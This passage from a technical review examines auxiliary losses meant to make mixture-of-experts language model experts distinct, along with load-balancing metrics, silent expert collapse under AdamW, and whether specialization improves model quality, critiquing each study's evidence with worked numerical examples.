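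The second-largest gain has the same problem. The original model scored 7.3% on MATH500, a set of harder problems. The score fell to 5.5% with the balancing loss and rose to 10.8% with the new losses. The balancing loss may be very harmful in fine-tuning, or the baseline run may have been poorly tuned.

The scores are also low in absolute terms. On MMLU, where guessing among four answers gives 25%, the fine-tuned models scored between 27% and 40%. DeepSeek's 15.7-billion-parameter comparison model scored 51% to 52% in the tests described earlier, though probably with different prompts.

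Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their scores differ from the models' published ones. They started from versions without instruction tuning, gave no worked examples in the prompts, and limited answers to 512 tokens. The conditions were the same for every method, so the comparison can still be fair. But some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected format or within the limit, rather than better knowledge or reasoning.

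Another test on Moonlight gives some support for this. With answers limited to 512 tokens, the version trained with the new losses scored 6.1 points higher on MMLU than the original model. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the gap narrowed to 2.5 points. It also narrowed on GSM8K, from 6.4 to 3.5 points, but widened on MATH500, from 5.9 to 9.7 points, so answer length cannot explain the whole difference between the models. The researchers did not report scores at the longer limits for a model fine-tuned with only the balancing loss, which would have been a more useful comparison.

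### Effects on the experts and the router

Guo and colleagues measured expert overlap to check whether the experts had become more distinct. They labeled each vector in a sample with an expert, then calculated the fraction of its nearest neighbors that belonged to a different expert. With both new losses, average overlap fell below 0.3, and they claim reductions of up to 45%.

Each new loss reduced overlap when the researchers added it alone to the balancing loss, but the orthogonality loss reduced it more than the variance loss did. Shortening all outputs equally cannot explain this result, because it would not change any vector's nearest neighbors.

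Lower overlap does not establish functional specialization, though. The definition does not specify whether the vectors are the experts' inputs or outputs. If they are inputs, the metric measures assignment specialization. If they are outputs, two identical experts can still have low overlap when they receive different kinds of token, like experts A and B in the code and prose example. Sending tokens to the wrong experts, or blocking each token's best experts as Dai and colleagues did, would have tested more directly whether the experts had become harder to replace.

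The evidence that routing became more varied is also hard to interpret. The paper claims that the variance of routing scores rose by more than 150%, but the metric in its appendix is the variance of the experts' mean scores around $1/N$. Two tokens with scores $(0.6, 0.4)$ and $(0.4, 0.6)$ give zero, and so do two tokens with scores $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$. A higher value would mean less even mean scores, which is not what the variance loss is for. Either the researchers measured something else or the increase does not show more varied routing.

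A comparison with a model trained without auxiliary losses could have tested the researchers' claim that the balancing loss blurs experts. They conclude that experts were more distinct without the balancing loss. However, they report higher routing variance and a higher silhouette coefficient, by more than 0.05, for the model with the loss. The silhouette coefficient compares each vector's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, and higher values mean better separation. If these figures are right, they are evidence against the conclusion. The researchers may have reversed the comparison, but as written it does not support the feedback loop.

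### Load and the choice of weights

The new losses did not noticeably affect load balance. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MaxVio settled at 2.48 whenever the balancing loss was used, with or without the new losses, and at 6.14 without the balancing loss, so the balancing loss did nearly all the balancing. Guo and colleagues report the typical difference between the MaxVio curves as at most 0.03 in one place and "under 8.63" in another. Only the first figure would support their claim that the new losses leave load balance intact, since 8.63 is larger than most of the MaxVio values themselves.

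The load was still very uneven with the balancing loss. A MaxVio of 2.48 means the busiest expert received about 3.5 times the average load. In Moonlight, MaxVio was 8.37 before fine-tuning and 7.23 after it with all three losses, so the busiest expert still received more than eight times the average. Narrow data may explain part of this imbalance, because a model can reasonably use a few experts for most mathematical text. These results show that the new losses preserved the existing balance, but not that strong specialization is compatible with an even load.

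The researchers also varied the weights on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The table gives the average score over the five benchmarks they reported for these runs, with the balancing loss alone for comparison:

| Setting | Average score | MaxVio |
|---|---|---|
| All three weights at 0.001 | 41.6 | 2.52 |
| Orthogonality weight at 0.0001 | 38.2 | 3.05 |
| Variance weight at 0.0001 | 39.6 | 2.77 |
| Balancing weight at 0.0001 | 38.9 | 4.57 |
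| Balancing loss alone, at 0.001 | 37.0 | about 2.5 |

Reducing any one weight removed between 45% and 74% of the 4.6-point advantage over the balancing loss alone, although Guo and colleagues call these results stable and close to optimal. They tried no weight above 0.001, so the best setting could lie outside the range they tested.

The last two rows also complicate their diagnosis that balancing harms the model. With the new losses present, cutting the balancing weight tenfold lowered the average by 2.7 points. In a separate comparison, removing all the auxiliary losses gave better scores than using only the balancing loss, which is consistent with the diagnosis. Balancing may become useful once other losses keep the experts distinct, but the two results could also reflect chance differences between runs.

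### Other data and other models

If the new losses work by reducing a conflict that narrow data makes worse, they should help less on varied data. Guo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Moonlight on 18,000 examples of mathematics, science and programming. The average score across five benchmarks rose from 56.6 with the balancing loss to 64.4 with the new losses, a gain of 7.8 points, compared with 4.2 points on the same benchmarks in the main experiments. They take the result as a sign of robustness, but it does not fit their explanation of why the method works. The larger data set may have given the losses more time to take effect.

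The training data may also overlap with the test data. The paper lists HumanEval and GPQA, a set of science questions, as sources of training examples for this mix, and it reports scores on both. If the model trained on the problems used to test it, those scores partly reflect memorization. This would affect every method in the comparison, but it could favor whichever one fitted the training data fastest.

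The gains were smaller on two models without shared experts. Compared with the balancing loss alone, the average over the same five benchmarks rose by 1.9 points on Mixtral and 2.8 points on Phi-MoE. Mixtral's HumanEval score fell from 39.7% to 37.7% with the new losses, although the paper claims an improvement on all tasks. Mixtral may have gained less because it uses two experts per token, so the orthogonality loss has only one pair to separate. DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses six, which gives 15 pairs.

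All these experiments concern fine-tuning. DeepSeek-MoE-16B had already trained on two trillion tokens and Moonlight on 5.7 trillion, so their experts were no longer interchangeable when the new losses were added. During pretraining, the losses would apply while the experts are still nearly alike and early routing is still settling. An orthogonality loss could help experts diverge at that stage, or it could force them apart before training on the task loss reveals which differences are useful. LoRA also limits how much each expert can change. Guo and colleagues say that it does not differ fundamentally from training all the parameters, but they did not compare the two.

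## Later losses for distinct experts, including in pretraining

Guo and colleagues tested their orthogonality and variance losses only in fine-tuning. Papers from 2026 propose other losses, some for language models trained from scratch. These losses push apart vectors inside the experts, the sets of tokens that experts receive, or the way experts' outputs vary over a batch.

### Activations inside the experts

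In most recent models, an expert first turns the token's vector into an inner vector $z_i$, and a final matrix $W_i$ then turns $z_i$ into the expert's output. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* introduces a loss on these inner vectors. For each token, it adds up the squared cosine similarities between the selected experts:

$$L_{\text{act}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \cos^2(z_i, z_j)$$

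Shortening the vectors lowers the orthogonality loss but not this one, because the cosine depends only on the angle between them.

The researchers give two reasons for comparing inner vectors. First, if two experts with final matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ have the same inner vector $z$ for a token, their combined output, ignoring gate values, is $W_1 z + W_2 z = (W_1 + W_2) z$, so a single expert could replace both. Second, on a single token, the gradients for two experts' final matrices have the same cosine similarity as the inner vectors, so orthogonal inner vectors lead to orthogonal updates. But training adds up gradients over a whole batch, and these sums can be similar even if the inner vectors are orthogonal for every token.

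Experts with orthogonal inner vectors can also compute the same function, because the order of the entries is arbitrary. Suppose expert A's inner vector is $(a, 0)$ and its final matrix computes the output from the first entry. Expert B's inner vector is $(0, a)$, and its final matrix computes the same output from the second entry. The two experts produce the same output for every token, but the loss is zero. Two experts with the same inner vector but different final matrices receive the full penalty, even though their outputs can be very different.

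### A path loss that rewards decisive routing

The same paper adds a second loss, which is meant to make tokens follow consistent paths through the model, such as expert 3 in layer 7 followed by expert 5 in layer 8. It multiplies an expert's score $s_i$ in one layer by an expert's score $s'_j$ in the next. For each expert in the first layer, it then adds up the $k$ largest products:

$$L_{\text{path}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} s_i \, s'_j$$

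As printed, this formula favors decisive routing in the second layer, no matter which experts the token used before, so it does not reward paths. Whichever expert $i$ comes first, its $k$ largest products involve the same experts, those with the highest scores in the second layer. Since the first layer's softmax scores $s_i$ sum to 1, the loss is minus the sum of the $k$ highest scores in the second layer. With $k = 1$ and scores of (0.7, 0.3) and then (0.8, 0.2), it is $-(0.7 \cdot 0.8 + 0.3 \cdot 0.8) = -0.8$.

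The researchers' code may compute something else, because the paper also mentions storing statistics on transitions between experts. Their plots show stronger links between experts in adjacent layers with the loss, though more decisive routing might also strengthen those links.

### Tests against the orthogonality and variance losses

The researchers trained models of three sizes on 30 to 50 billion tokens of web text. The smallest used 2 of 16 experts per token, the middle one 4 of 64 and the largest 6 of 96. All runs in the table used a balancing loss with a weight of 0.01. Some also used the z-loss, a common penalty on large logits that makes training more stable. The values are validation perplexities.

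| Added losses | 0.4 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.01 | 12.50 | 9.68 |
| Orthogonality and variance | 14.27 | 12.71 | 9.84 |
| Activation and path | 13.75 | 12.27 | 9.48 |
| z-loss | 13.80 | 12.33 | 9.52 |
| z-loss, orthogonality and variance | 14.15 | 12.67 | 9.82 |
| z-loss, activation and path | 13.63 | 12.17 | 9.42 |

The activation and path losses lowered perplexity by about 2% on their own, but only by 1.1% to 1.3% when the model already had the z-loss. The paper's introduction gives a figure of up to 2.7%, which includes the z-loss's contribution. In a second series of models, which had a shared expert and bias balancing, the gain over the z-loss was about 0.7%. The middle-sized models gave nearly the same results across three random seeds, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

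Most of the gain came from the path loss. In the 1.1-billion-parameter model without the z-loss, the activation loss alone lowered perplexity by 0.06 and the path loss alone by 0.17. Together they lowered it by 0.23, the sum of the two separate reductions. If the printed formula is right, decisive routing helped more than making experts' inner vectors distinct.

The orthogonality and variance losses raised perplexity by 1.5% to 3.3% in every comparison, including those with a shared expert. A different group ran this pretraining test of the pair, and it may not have been fair. The researchers tried several weights for their own losses but report no such search for the pair. They also describe the variance loss as acting on logits, whereas Guo and colleagues defined it on routing scores. If the comparison used logits, it tested a different and less stable loss, because logits can grow without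 limit, while scores lie between 0 and 1, which limits their variance.

In fine-tuning, the pair did help. The researchers used LoRA to adapt three models of about 16 billion parameters, including Ling-mini-2.0, which they trained with bias balancing instead of a balancing loss. Averaging the scores on eight benchmarks gives these percentages:

| Model | Balancing only | With orthogonality and variance | With activation and path |
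|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 34.8 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 40.6 | 41.4 | 45.2 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 63.4 | 64.9 | 67.2 |

The pair gained 0.8 to 1.5 points in the outside test, compared with 4.4 to 8.1 in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. The benchmarks and training data differed, so the gains are not strictly comparable, but the outside test supports a much smaller benefit.

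The researchers fine-tuned all parameters of the paper's largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 38 billion tokens of internal data, with and without the activation and path losses. With the losses, the HumanEval score was 95.7%, up from 92.1%, or six more problems solved out of 164. The GSM8K score rose from 93.3% to 94.2%, and the score on a set of 500 harder mathematics problems rose from 94.0% to 94.2%, or one more problem. The MMLU score rose by 0.9 points, although the score on its humanities questions fell by 0.5. The comparison did not include the orthogonality and variance losses. These results add little to the evidence from pretraining because the scores are so close to the maximum and the paper reports no repeated runs.

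The evidence on balance is also thin. The balancing loss follows almost the same curve with and without the new losses, but as the second section explained, its value is a poor measure of how even the load is. The researchers give no MaxVio or counts per expert. Assignments did become slightly more stable with the new losses. Early in training, 49.0% of tokens kept the same top expert over 1,000 steps, compared with 47.5% without them, but stable assignments are not necessarily specialized.

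### Sets of tokens in place of the balancing loss

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Function Over Form*, drop the balancing loss altogether. Their loss compares the sets of tokens that experts receive. Let $d_{ij}$ be the number of tokens that exactly one of experts $i$ and $j$ processes. If each of $T$ tokens uses $k$ of $N$ experts, these distances always add up to $T k (N - k)$ over all pairs. The loss is, apart from a scaling factor, the sum of their squares:

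$$L_{\text{pair}} = \sum_{i < j} d_{ij}^2$$

Because the total is constant, the sum of squares is lowest when all distances are equal. Idle experts prevent this because the distance between two idle experts is zero, so other distances must be larger.

Suppose 15 tokens each use two of six experts:

| Arrangement | Tokens per expert | Distances | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens use experts 1 and 2 | 15, 15, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 15 for 8 pairs, 0 for 7 | 1,800 |
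| Three fixed pairs take five tokens each | 5 each | 10 for 12 pairs, 0 for 3 | 1,200 |
| Each of the 15 possible pairs takes one token | 5 each | 8 for all 15 pairs | 960 |

The loss penalizes collapse most, so it can replace a balancing loss. Of the two balanced arrangements, it is lower for the one in which every expert is paired with every other. He and colleagues claim that equal distances give each pair of experts the smallest possible overlap. But the total overlap depends only on $k$ and the number of tokens, so equal distances only spread it evenly. With many tokens, choosing a pair at random for each token would come close to the last row, although the experts would not specialize at all.

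The loss may even work against specialization by domain. If experts 1 and 2 process all the code in the second arrangement, the loss pushes them to work with other experts instead. This pressure is weak in large layers, where the method mainly controls the load. With 8 of 128 experts per token, sending tokens to fixed groups of eight gives a loss only 6% above the minimum, while sending every token to the same eight gives about 8.5 times the minimum.

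As with the balancing loss, the counts provide no gradient, so the method treats the distances as constants and passes the gradient through the routing scores. If a token uses expert $i$, the loss lowers that expert's score in proportion to its total distance from the experts the token does not use. This lowers a busy expert's score fastest. The formula would also raise the scores of unselected experts, but the paper describes setting those scores to zero first, which would block that gradient, so it is unclear how directly the loss can bring an idle expert back into use.

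### Copies of busy experts

The method leaves the load uneven, partly because it works best at a weight of only 0.00001. To keep devices from waiting for each other, He and colleagues place copies of busy experts, called replica experts, on devices with less work. Before each global batch, a controller chooses the copies based on recent loads. Within each micro-batch, the system divides the tokens between an expert and its copies according to the current load.

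In the earlier example, four devices have 400, 250, 200 and 150 tokens, an average of 250. A copy of the first device's expert on the last device can take 100 of its tokens, and another copy on the third device can take 50, so every device has 250. The copies use the same weights as the original, and the system adds their gradients to the original's, so the expert still learns from all 400 tokens. The replicas therefore balance the load across devices without changing the routing.

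Without copies, the busiest device had up to twice the average load. One copy per device made the imbalance smaller than with bias balancing, and two nearly removed it. These measurements are of load per device, not per expert, so they are not comparable with the MaxVio values in earlier sections. On one cluster of H20 processors, the pairwise loss alone ran 7% slower than bias balancing, and adding two copies per device reduced the gap to 2%.

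### Results of the pairwise loss

He and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, 0.5 billion of them active, on 100 billion tokens. Each token used 8 of 128 experts. The table compares methods by perplexity, the average percentage score on six tests, and the similarity between experts in two layers. The pairwise loss and the balancing loss both use counts from the global batch.

| Method | Perplexity | Test average | Similarity, layer 4 | Similarity, layer 8 |
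|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing loss | 8.460 | 24.3 | 0.089 | 0.077 |
| Bias balancing | 8.462 | 24.6 | 0.263 | 0.115 |
| Orthogonal router vectors | 8.466 | 23.1 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Pairwise loss | 8.443 | 25.6 | 0.086 | 0.071 |

The pairwise loss did best on all six tests, but its perplexity was only 0.2% lower than that of the balancing loss. In a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, its perplexity was again 0.2% lower, and its average test score was 48.8, compared with 47.1 for the balancing loss and 48.2 for bias balancing. The paper reports no repeated runs, so it is hard to tell how much of these small differences is due to chance.

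The similarity measure is more informative about functional specialization than most measures are. The researchers passed the same tokens through every expert, bypassing the router, and compared how the experts' inner vectors varied across those tokens. Unlike the activation loss, this measure does not depend on the order of the vectors' entries, though it still ignores the final matrices. Bias balancing produced by far the most similar experts, especially in layer 4. The pairwise loss made experts only slightly less similar than the ordinary balancing loss did, which is expected if the pairwise loss mainly controls the load.

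The pairwise loss's advantage over bias balancing also depended on the number of experts. In a two-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, it did slightly worse with 32 experts, better with 64, and better by a larger margin with 128. He and colleagues suggest that collapse and redundancy become more severe as the number of experts grows, so the loss has more to correct.

The formula suggests another explanation. If each token used eight experts in all these runs, fixed groups of eight would have a loss 29% above the minimum with 32 experts, 13% with 64 and 6% with 128. So the penalty for experts working in groups would be largest in the smallest layer, where the method did worst.

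### Outputs normalized over a batch

Nguyen and colleagues study domain generalization, in which a model trains on several kinds of data and must then handle a kind it has never seen. One of their data sets, PACS, contains photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They attach six experts to a pretrained image encoder, so their results don't cover language models or pretraining.

Their loss collects each expert's outputs for a batch of $B$ images into a matrix $H_i$, with one row per image. It divides this matrix by its overall length, the square root of the sum of all its squared entries, to get $\tilde H_i$. The loss is then

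$$L_{\text{norm}} = \sum_{i \neq j} \Big\| \frac{1}{B} \tilde H_i^\top \tilde H_j \Big\|^2$$

where the squared norm is the sum of the squared entries. Dividing by the overall length removes the reward for shrinking all outputs equally.

However, the formula does not measure the angle between two outputs for the same image, as a batch of two images shows:

| Expert A's outputs | Expert B's outputs | Value for the pair |
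|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 0) | (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 0 |

The first two experts are identical, and the next two always give outputs at right angles, but both pairs receive the same penalty. The last pair receives none because each expert responds to a different image. The loss is therefore lower when the experts' outputs vary differently over the batch. An expert can also lower it by shrinking its outputs for only some images.

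On PACS, adding this loss to the rest of the method raised accuracy from 88.8% to 90.9%, averaged across unseen domains. The average cosine similarity between experts fell from 0.36 to about zero. But the load became much less even despite a separate balancing term, with the standard deviation of the experts' average routing scores rising from 0.12 to 0.36. If one of six experts received all the routing weight, the standard deviation would be 0.37, or 0.41 with the sample formula. One expert must therefore have had at least about 80% of the weight in a typical run. The most accurate model was close to routing collapse, so its accuracy can hardly have come from six specialists sharing the work.

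### Why separating one quantity need not separate the others

Besides outputs and token sets, a loss can push apart the router's vectors, which are part of the model's weights. One such loss, which He and colleagues take from Baidu's ERNIE team, penalizes the squared cosine similarity between each pair of router vectors. The "orthogonal router vectors" in the table of pairwise results come from this loss.

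Three tiny layers, each with two experts, A and B, show that these targets are independent. In the first two layers, each token uses only the expert with the larger dot product, while in the third, every token uses both.

| Router vectors | Tokens | What the experts compute | Distinct | Not distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | Both multiply by 3 | Router vectors, token sets | Outputs |
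| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (3, 1) and (3, 2) | A keeps the first entry, B the second | Router vectors, outputs | Tokens, which all go to A |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (3, 1) and (3, 2) | A keeps the first entry, B the second | Outputs | Router vectors, token sets |

The second layer resembles what He and colleagues observed with orthogonal router vectors. Their experts were among the least similar of any method, but the load was the most skewed and the average test score was the lowest. Router vectors can be at right angles to each other and still point away from most of the tokens. The experts in the PACS model also had distinct outputs, but one of them handled most of the load.

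The activation loss cannot rule out the third layer, because it compares only experts that process the same token and does not directly influence which tokens they receive. The pairwise loss acts on token sets, so it can affect what the experts compute only through the data they train on.

When a group tested another group's loss, the loss did worse than in the original work or failed to beat ordinary balancing. The orthogonality and variance pair raised perplexity in pretraining and brought smaller gains in fine-tuning than first reported, and the model with orthogonal router vectors scored below the one with the plain balancing loss. The gains for the activation, path, pairwise and normalized losses all come from the groups that proposed them, and their papers do not test one another's losses.

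## What load counts miss, and whether distinct experts help the model

Balancing the load and making experts more distinct are both meant to improve the model, but neither guarantees that the experts contribute to its predictions. In some large models from 2026, whole layers of experts received ordinary shares of the tokens but had almost no effect on the predictions.

### Experts that shrink without warning

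Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this failure in an August blog post. Their main model has about 60 billion parameters, one billion of them active. Each of its 31 expert layers has one shared expert and 768 routed experts, eight of which process each token. They balanced the load with a bias, using the usual step of 0.001, and trained the model with AdamW on about 280 billion tokens.

In the lower expert layers, the routed experts' weights grew at first and then shrank, eventually to less than a tenth of their initial size in some runs. The shared expert's weights stayed at a normal size. When the researchers masked every routed expert in an affected layer, the model's quality barely changed. The training and validation losses had kept falling as usual, and the load measures had shown no distinctive sign of the problem.

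Load counts miss this because they record which experts the router selects, not what those experts output. Each expert in these models multiplies the results of two matrices entry by entry and passes the product through a third. If all three matrices shrink to a tenth of their size, the output falls to roughly a thousandth, but the expert still counts fully towards the load. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), for example, counts an expert as dead only if the router never selects it, so shrunken experts that the router still selects would not count as dead.

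### How AdamW lets weak experts shrink

AdamW divides the running average of a parameter's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus a small constant $\varepsilon$, which prevents division by zero. It also applies weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. If the gradient stays at a constant value $g$, a parameter $w$ changes at each step by

$$\Delta w = -r\Big(\frac{g}{|g| + \varepsilon} + 0.1\,w\Big)$$

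where $r$ is the learning rate and 0.1 is the strength of the weight decay in these experiments.

With the usual $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, a gradient of size $10^{-6}$ gives the fraction a magnitude of 0.99, so the division almost cancels the gradient's scale. A gradient of size $10^{-11}$ gives a magnitude of only 0.001. If $w$ is 0.02, weight decay contributes 0.002, so the parameter shrinks even if the gradient term would increase it. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$, the fraction's magnitude would be 0.91, and the gradient term would again be larger than the decay term.

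Jin and colleagues found that gradients in the lower layers can be far smaller than $10^{-8}$. As an expert's three matrices shrink, their gradients also shrink, because the gradient for each matrix is proportional to the size of the other two. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ or switching to Muon largely prevented the collapse. Muon also uses an $\varepsilon$, but applies it to a whole matrix. Jin and colleagues estimate that its usual value of $10^{-7}$ corresponds to about $10^{-11}$ in AdamW for matrices of this shape.

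However, keeping the weights at a normal size did not make the experts useful. Test scores did not improve accordingly, and Hernanz notes that masking the lower experts still had little effect on the Muon-trained model. The optimizer explains why the weights shrank, but not why the experts received such small gradients.

### A temporary loss for the first expert layer

Jin and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in the first few thousand training steps. A Transformer adds each layer's output to the token's vector, so later layers can learn to predict well without the first expert layer. Once they no longer depend on it, its experts receive almost no gradient and have little chance to recover.

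Their remedy is to add an extra loss early in training. This loss measures how well the first expert layer's output predicts the next token when it is sent straight to the model's final prediction step. Later layers cannot reduce this loss, so the first expert layer has to learn something useful itself. Once later layers rely on what it has learned, the ordinary loss is enough to preserve it.

In a model with 180 billion parameters, they applied the extra loss for only 4,000 of 135,000 steps. It prevented the collapse and improved both validation loss and load balance. Scores rose by 2.8 points on MMLU and by 4.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version. These gains suggest that silent death wastes capacity, but they do not show how much the revived experts contributed, because the extra loss also trains the shared expert and the attention layers beneath it.

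The researchers made the 60-billion-parameter model sparser, narrower and deeper than most so that the failure would be easier to reproduce, but they also report collapsed layers in the open models MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. In Kimi K3 they found another problem that load figures don't show. In some layers, the bias overrode the router's top choice for more than 70% of tokens, occasionally selecting experts that the router had ranked below 400th.

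### The z-loss in early and late layers

In a companion post, Li, Jin and colleagues distinguish two ways experts can fail. Over-specialization is the usual routing collapse, in which a few experts dominate. In under-specialization, the load can be perfectly even, but the experts respond to similar tokens and produce weak outputs that add little to the shared expert's. They studied models with about 50 billion parameters and 512 experts, of which each token used eight. With AdamW, under-specialization was more common in early layers and over-specialization in late ones.

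They look for under-specialization with the top-k margin, which is the highest logit minus the lowest logit among a token's selected experts. If the margin is small, the router scores the eight selected experts almost equally, so other experts would probably have worked as well. But a router can give equal logits to two very different experts, so a small margin does not prove that the experts are alike.

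The z-loss, which the previous section mentioned as a common penalty on large logits, affected the two ends of the model differently. Its usual form is

$$L_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\ln \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{z_{t,i}}\Big)^2$$

where $z_{t,i}$ is token $t$'s logit for expert $i$. Developers introduced it to keep the arithmetic stable, but many now treat it as a tool for balancing. Li, Jin and colleagues report that a large weight on the z-loss drives the experts of the last layer into collapse. The same loss happens to help the first layers, where the usual problem is under-specialization.

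The formula shows why the z-loss cannot be relied on to balance load or prevent collapse, though it does not explain why the z-loss would cause collapse. If all 512 logits are 0, the router has no preference, but the loss is $(\ln 512)^2 \approx 38.9$. If every token has a logit of 0 for expert 1 and −9 for the other 511, every token favors expert 1, but the loss is only about 0.004.

The effects of the z-loss are also easy to confuse with those of the balancing loss. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compares a model that uses bias balancing with one that uses a balancing loss and the z-loss. The router's vectors became much more alike in the second model, and the paper attributes this to the balancing loss. But with softmax scores, the balancing loss's gradients on a token's logits sum to zero, so in plain gradient descent it cannot move all the router's vectors in one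 direction. The z-loss's gradient has the same sign for every logit, so it can move them all in one direction and could have caused some of the similarity.

### Equal tokens, unequal gate values

Even when every expert receives the same number of tokens, a few can supply most of the layer's output. Suppose four tokens each use two of four experts, with these gate values:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
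|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Token B | 0.9 | – | 0.1 | – |
| Token C | – | 0.6 | – | 0.4 |
| Token D | – | – | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Tokens received | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total gate value | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Every expert receives two tokens, so MaxVio is 0. Li, Jin and colleagues propose applying the same formula to the experts' total gate values, and call the result MaxVio_mass. The mean total here is 1, so MaxVio_mass is $(1.8 - 1)/1 = 0.8$. Shazeer and colleagues had already used separate penalties for gate values and the number of examples in 2017.

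The difference also appears in trained models. Some routers replace the softmax with a function that can give experts a score of exactly zero, so top-k selection can include experts that contribute nothing. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) reports that the coefficient of variation of expert load was 0.341 for one such router and 0.339 for the softmax router. Counting only experts with a positive gate value raised the first router's figure to 0.388.

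MaxVio_mass misses some silent failures. When a token's selected experts have nearly equal gate values, as in an under-specialized layer, each expert's total gate value is almost proportional to its token count, so both versions of MaxVio give nearly the same result. Gate values also don't reflect the length of an expert's output, so a layer of shrunken experts can have a MaxVio_mass of zero. The credit used in robust training, which multiplies the gate value by the output's length, would reveal the shrunken experts.

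Uniform mean scores can also hide uneven token counts, as the second section showed. In early experiments for the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report*, the balancing loss made the mean scores in the lowest layer nearly uniform, but the busiest expert still received about three times as many tokens as it would under an even split.

### A limit to useful specialization

Experts that all contribute can still differ in how specialized they are. Lv, Ma and colleagues argue in *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (ICLR 2026) that more specialization helps only up to a point. They control specialization with a loss that ties each expert to its vector in the router.

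Tokens that go to expert $i$ usually have vectors similar to its router vector, so a slightly randomized copy of that vector can stand in for them. The method passes each stand-in through the first matrix of every expert. Let $M_{ij}$ be the length of the vector that expert $j$ produces from expert $i$'s stand-in, which the researchers take as a sign of how well expert $j$ suits such tokens. The loss is

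$$L_{\text{ERC}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j \neq i}\big[\max(M_{ij} - \alpha M_{ii}, 0) + \max(M_{ji} - \alpha M_{ii}, 0)\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is a chosen number, not a loss weight as in earlier sections. Suppose two experts have $M_{11} = 5$, $M_{12} = 4$, $M_{21} = 3$ and $M_{22} = 6$. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is zero because each expert responds most strongly to its own stand-in. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the limits are 2.5 and 3, and the loss counts any amount by which $M_{12}$ or $M_{21}$ exceeds each limit, giving $(1.5 + 0.5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.75$. A smaller $\alpha$ therefore requires the experts to respond more differently.

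The researchers' second measure is half the distance from a router vector to its nearest neighbor, divided by the vector's length. This value fell as they raised $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 1. They consider it informative only for models trained with their loss, because otherwise the router's vectors may not reflect what the experts can do.

The smaller of their two models had three billion parameters and sent each token to 8 of 64 experts. They trained it on 500 billion tokens and averaged its accuracy over ten tests. The best value of $\alpha$ was 1. Overly strict values lowered accuracy, but every value from 0.4 to 1 still beat the model trained without the loss. The gain was small with $\alpha = 2$ and almost disappeared with $\alpha = 3$.

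The larger model had 15 billion parameters and 256 experts, again with eight per token, and its best value was 0.5. Adding the loss raised the average score on eight harder tests from 45.8% to 47.0% and reduced training speed by less than 1%.

Lv and colleagues attribute the peak to the need for experts to work together. Every token needs a set of eight experts that can handle it, so when there are few experts to choose from, each must be fairly general. Experts can be more specialized when there are more of them, or when a shared expert covers general needs.

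The experiments are evidence that this loss can be too strict, but weaker evidence that experts can be too specialized. A smaller $\alpha$ increases both the penalty and the required differences, so the decline could come from conflict with the task loss. The larger model was also twice as deep, so its lower best $\alpha$ may not be due only to the number of experts.

The best setting for the smaller model, $\alpha = 1$, also does not require its experts to be distinct. If two experts are identical and respond to both stand-ins with vectors of length 3, all four values of $M$ are 3 and the loss is zero. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better match between router and experts. That match was poor in the model trained without the loss. In some layers, some experts responded to another expert's stand-in more than three times as strongly as they did to their own, or as that other expert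 did.

The paper argues that fine-tuning experiments, including those by Guo and colleagues, do not show that more specialization is always better. It also argues that orthogonal outputs are not the same as specialization, because orthogonality does not constrain the outputs' lengths and high-dimensional vectors are easily orthogonal. It questions the value of making the router's vectors orthogonal, since their average absolute cosine similarity in the smaller model was already 0.15 without a penalty to encourage orthogonality, and adding one helped little.

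### Why the studies seem to disagree

Several studies report that specialization and quality rise together, but they measure specialization in different ways. Two more studies complicate this finding. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) describes a loss that makes the router send each task mostly to one expert. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* applies the removal test from the first section to models trained repeatedly on the same data.

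| Study | What it measures | What happened to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | How often the router selects each expert in each domain | Perplexity improved with wider balancing scope |
| Hernanz | How differently four domains are spread over the experts | Loss improved with Muon |
| Guo and colleagues | How well vectors separate by expert | Test scores rose |
| *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* | How similar the experts' inner vectors are on the same token | Perplexity improved |
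| Lv and colleagues | How strongly experts respond to each other's stand-ins | Accuracy rose, then fell |
| *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* | How closely tasks match experts | Accuracy was about the same |
| *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* | How much the loss rises when an expert is removed | Removal cost rose with repetition, which causes overfitting |

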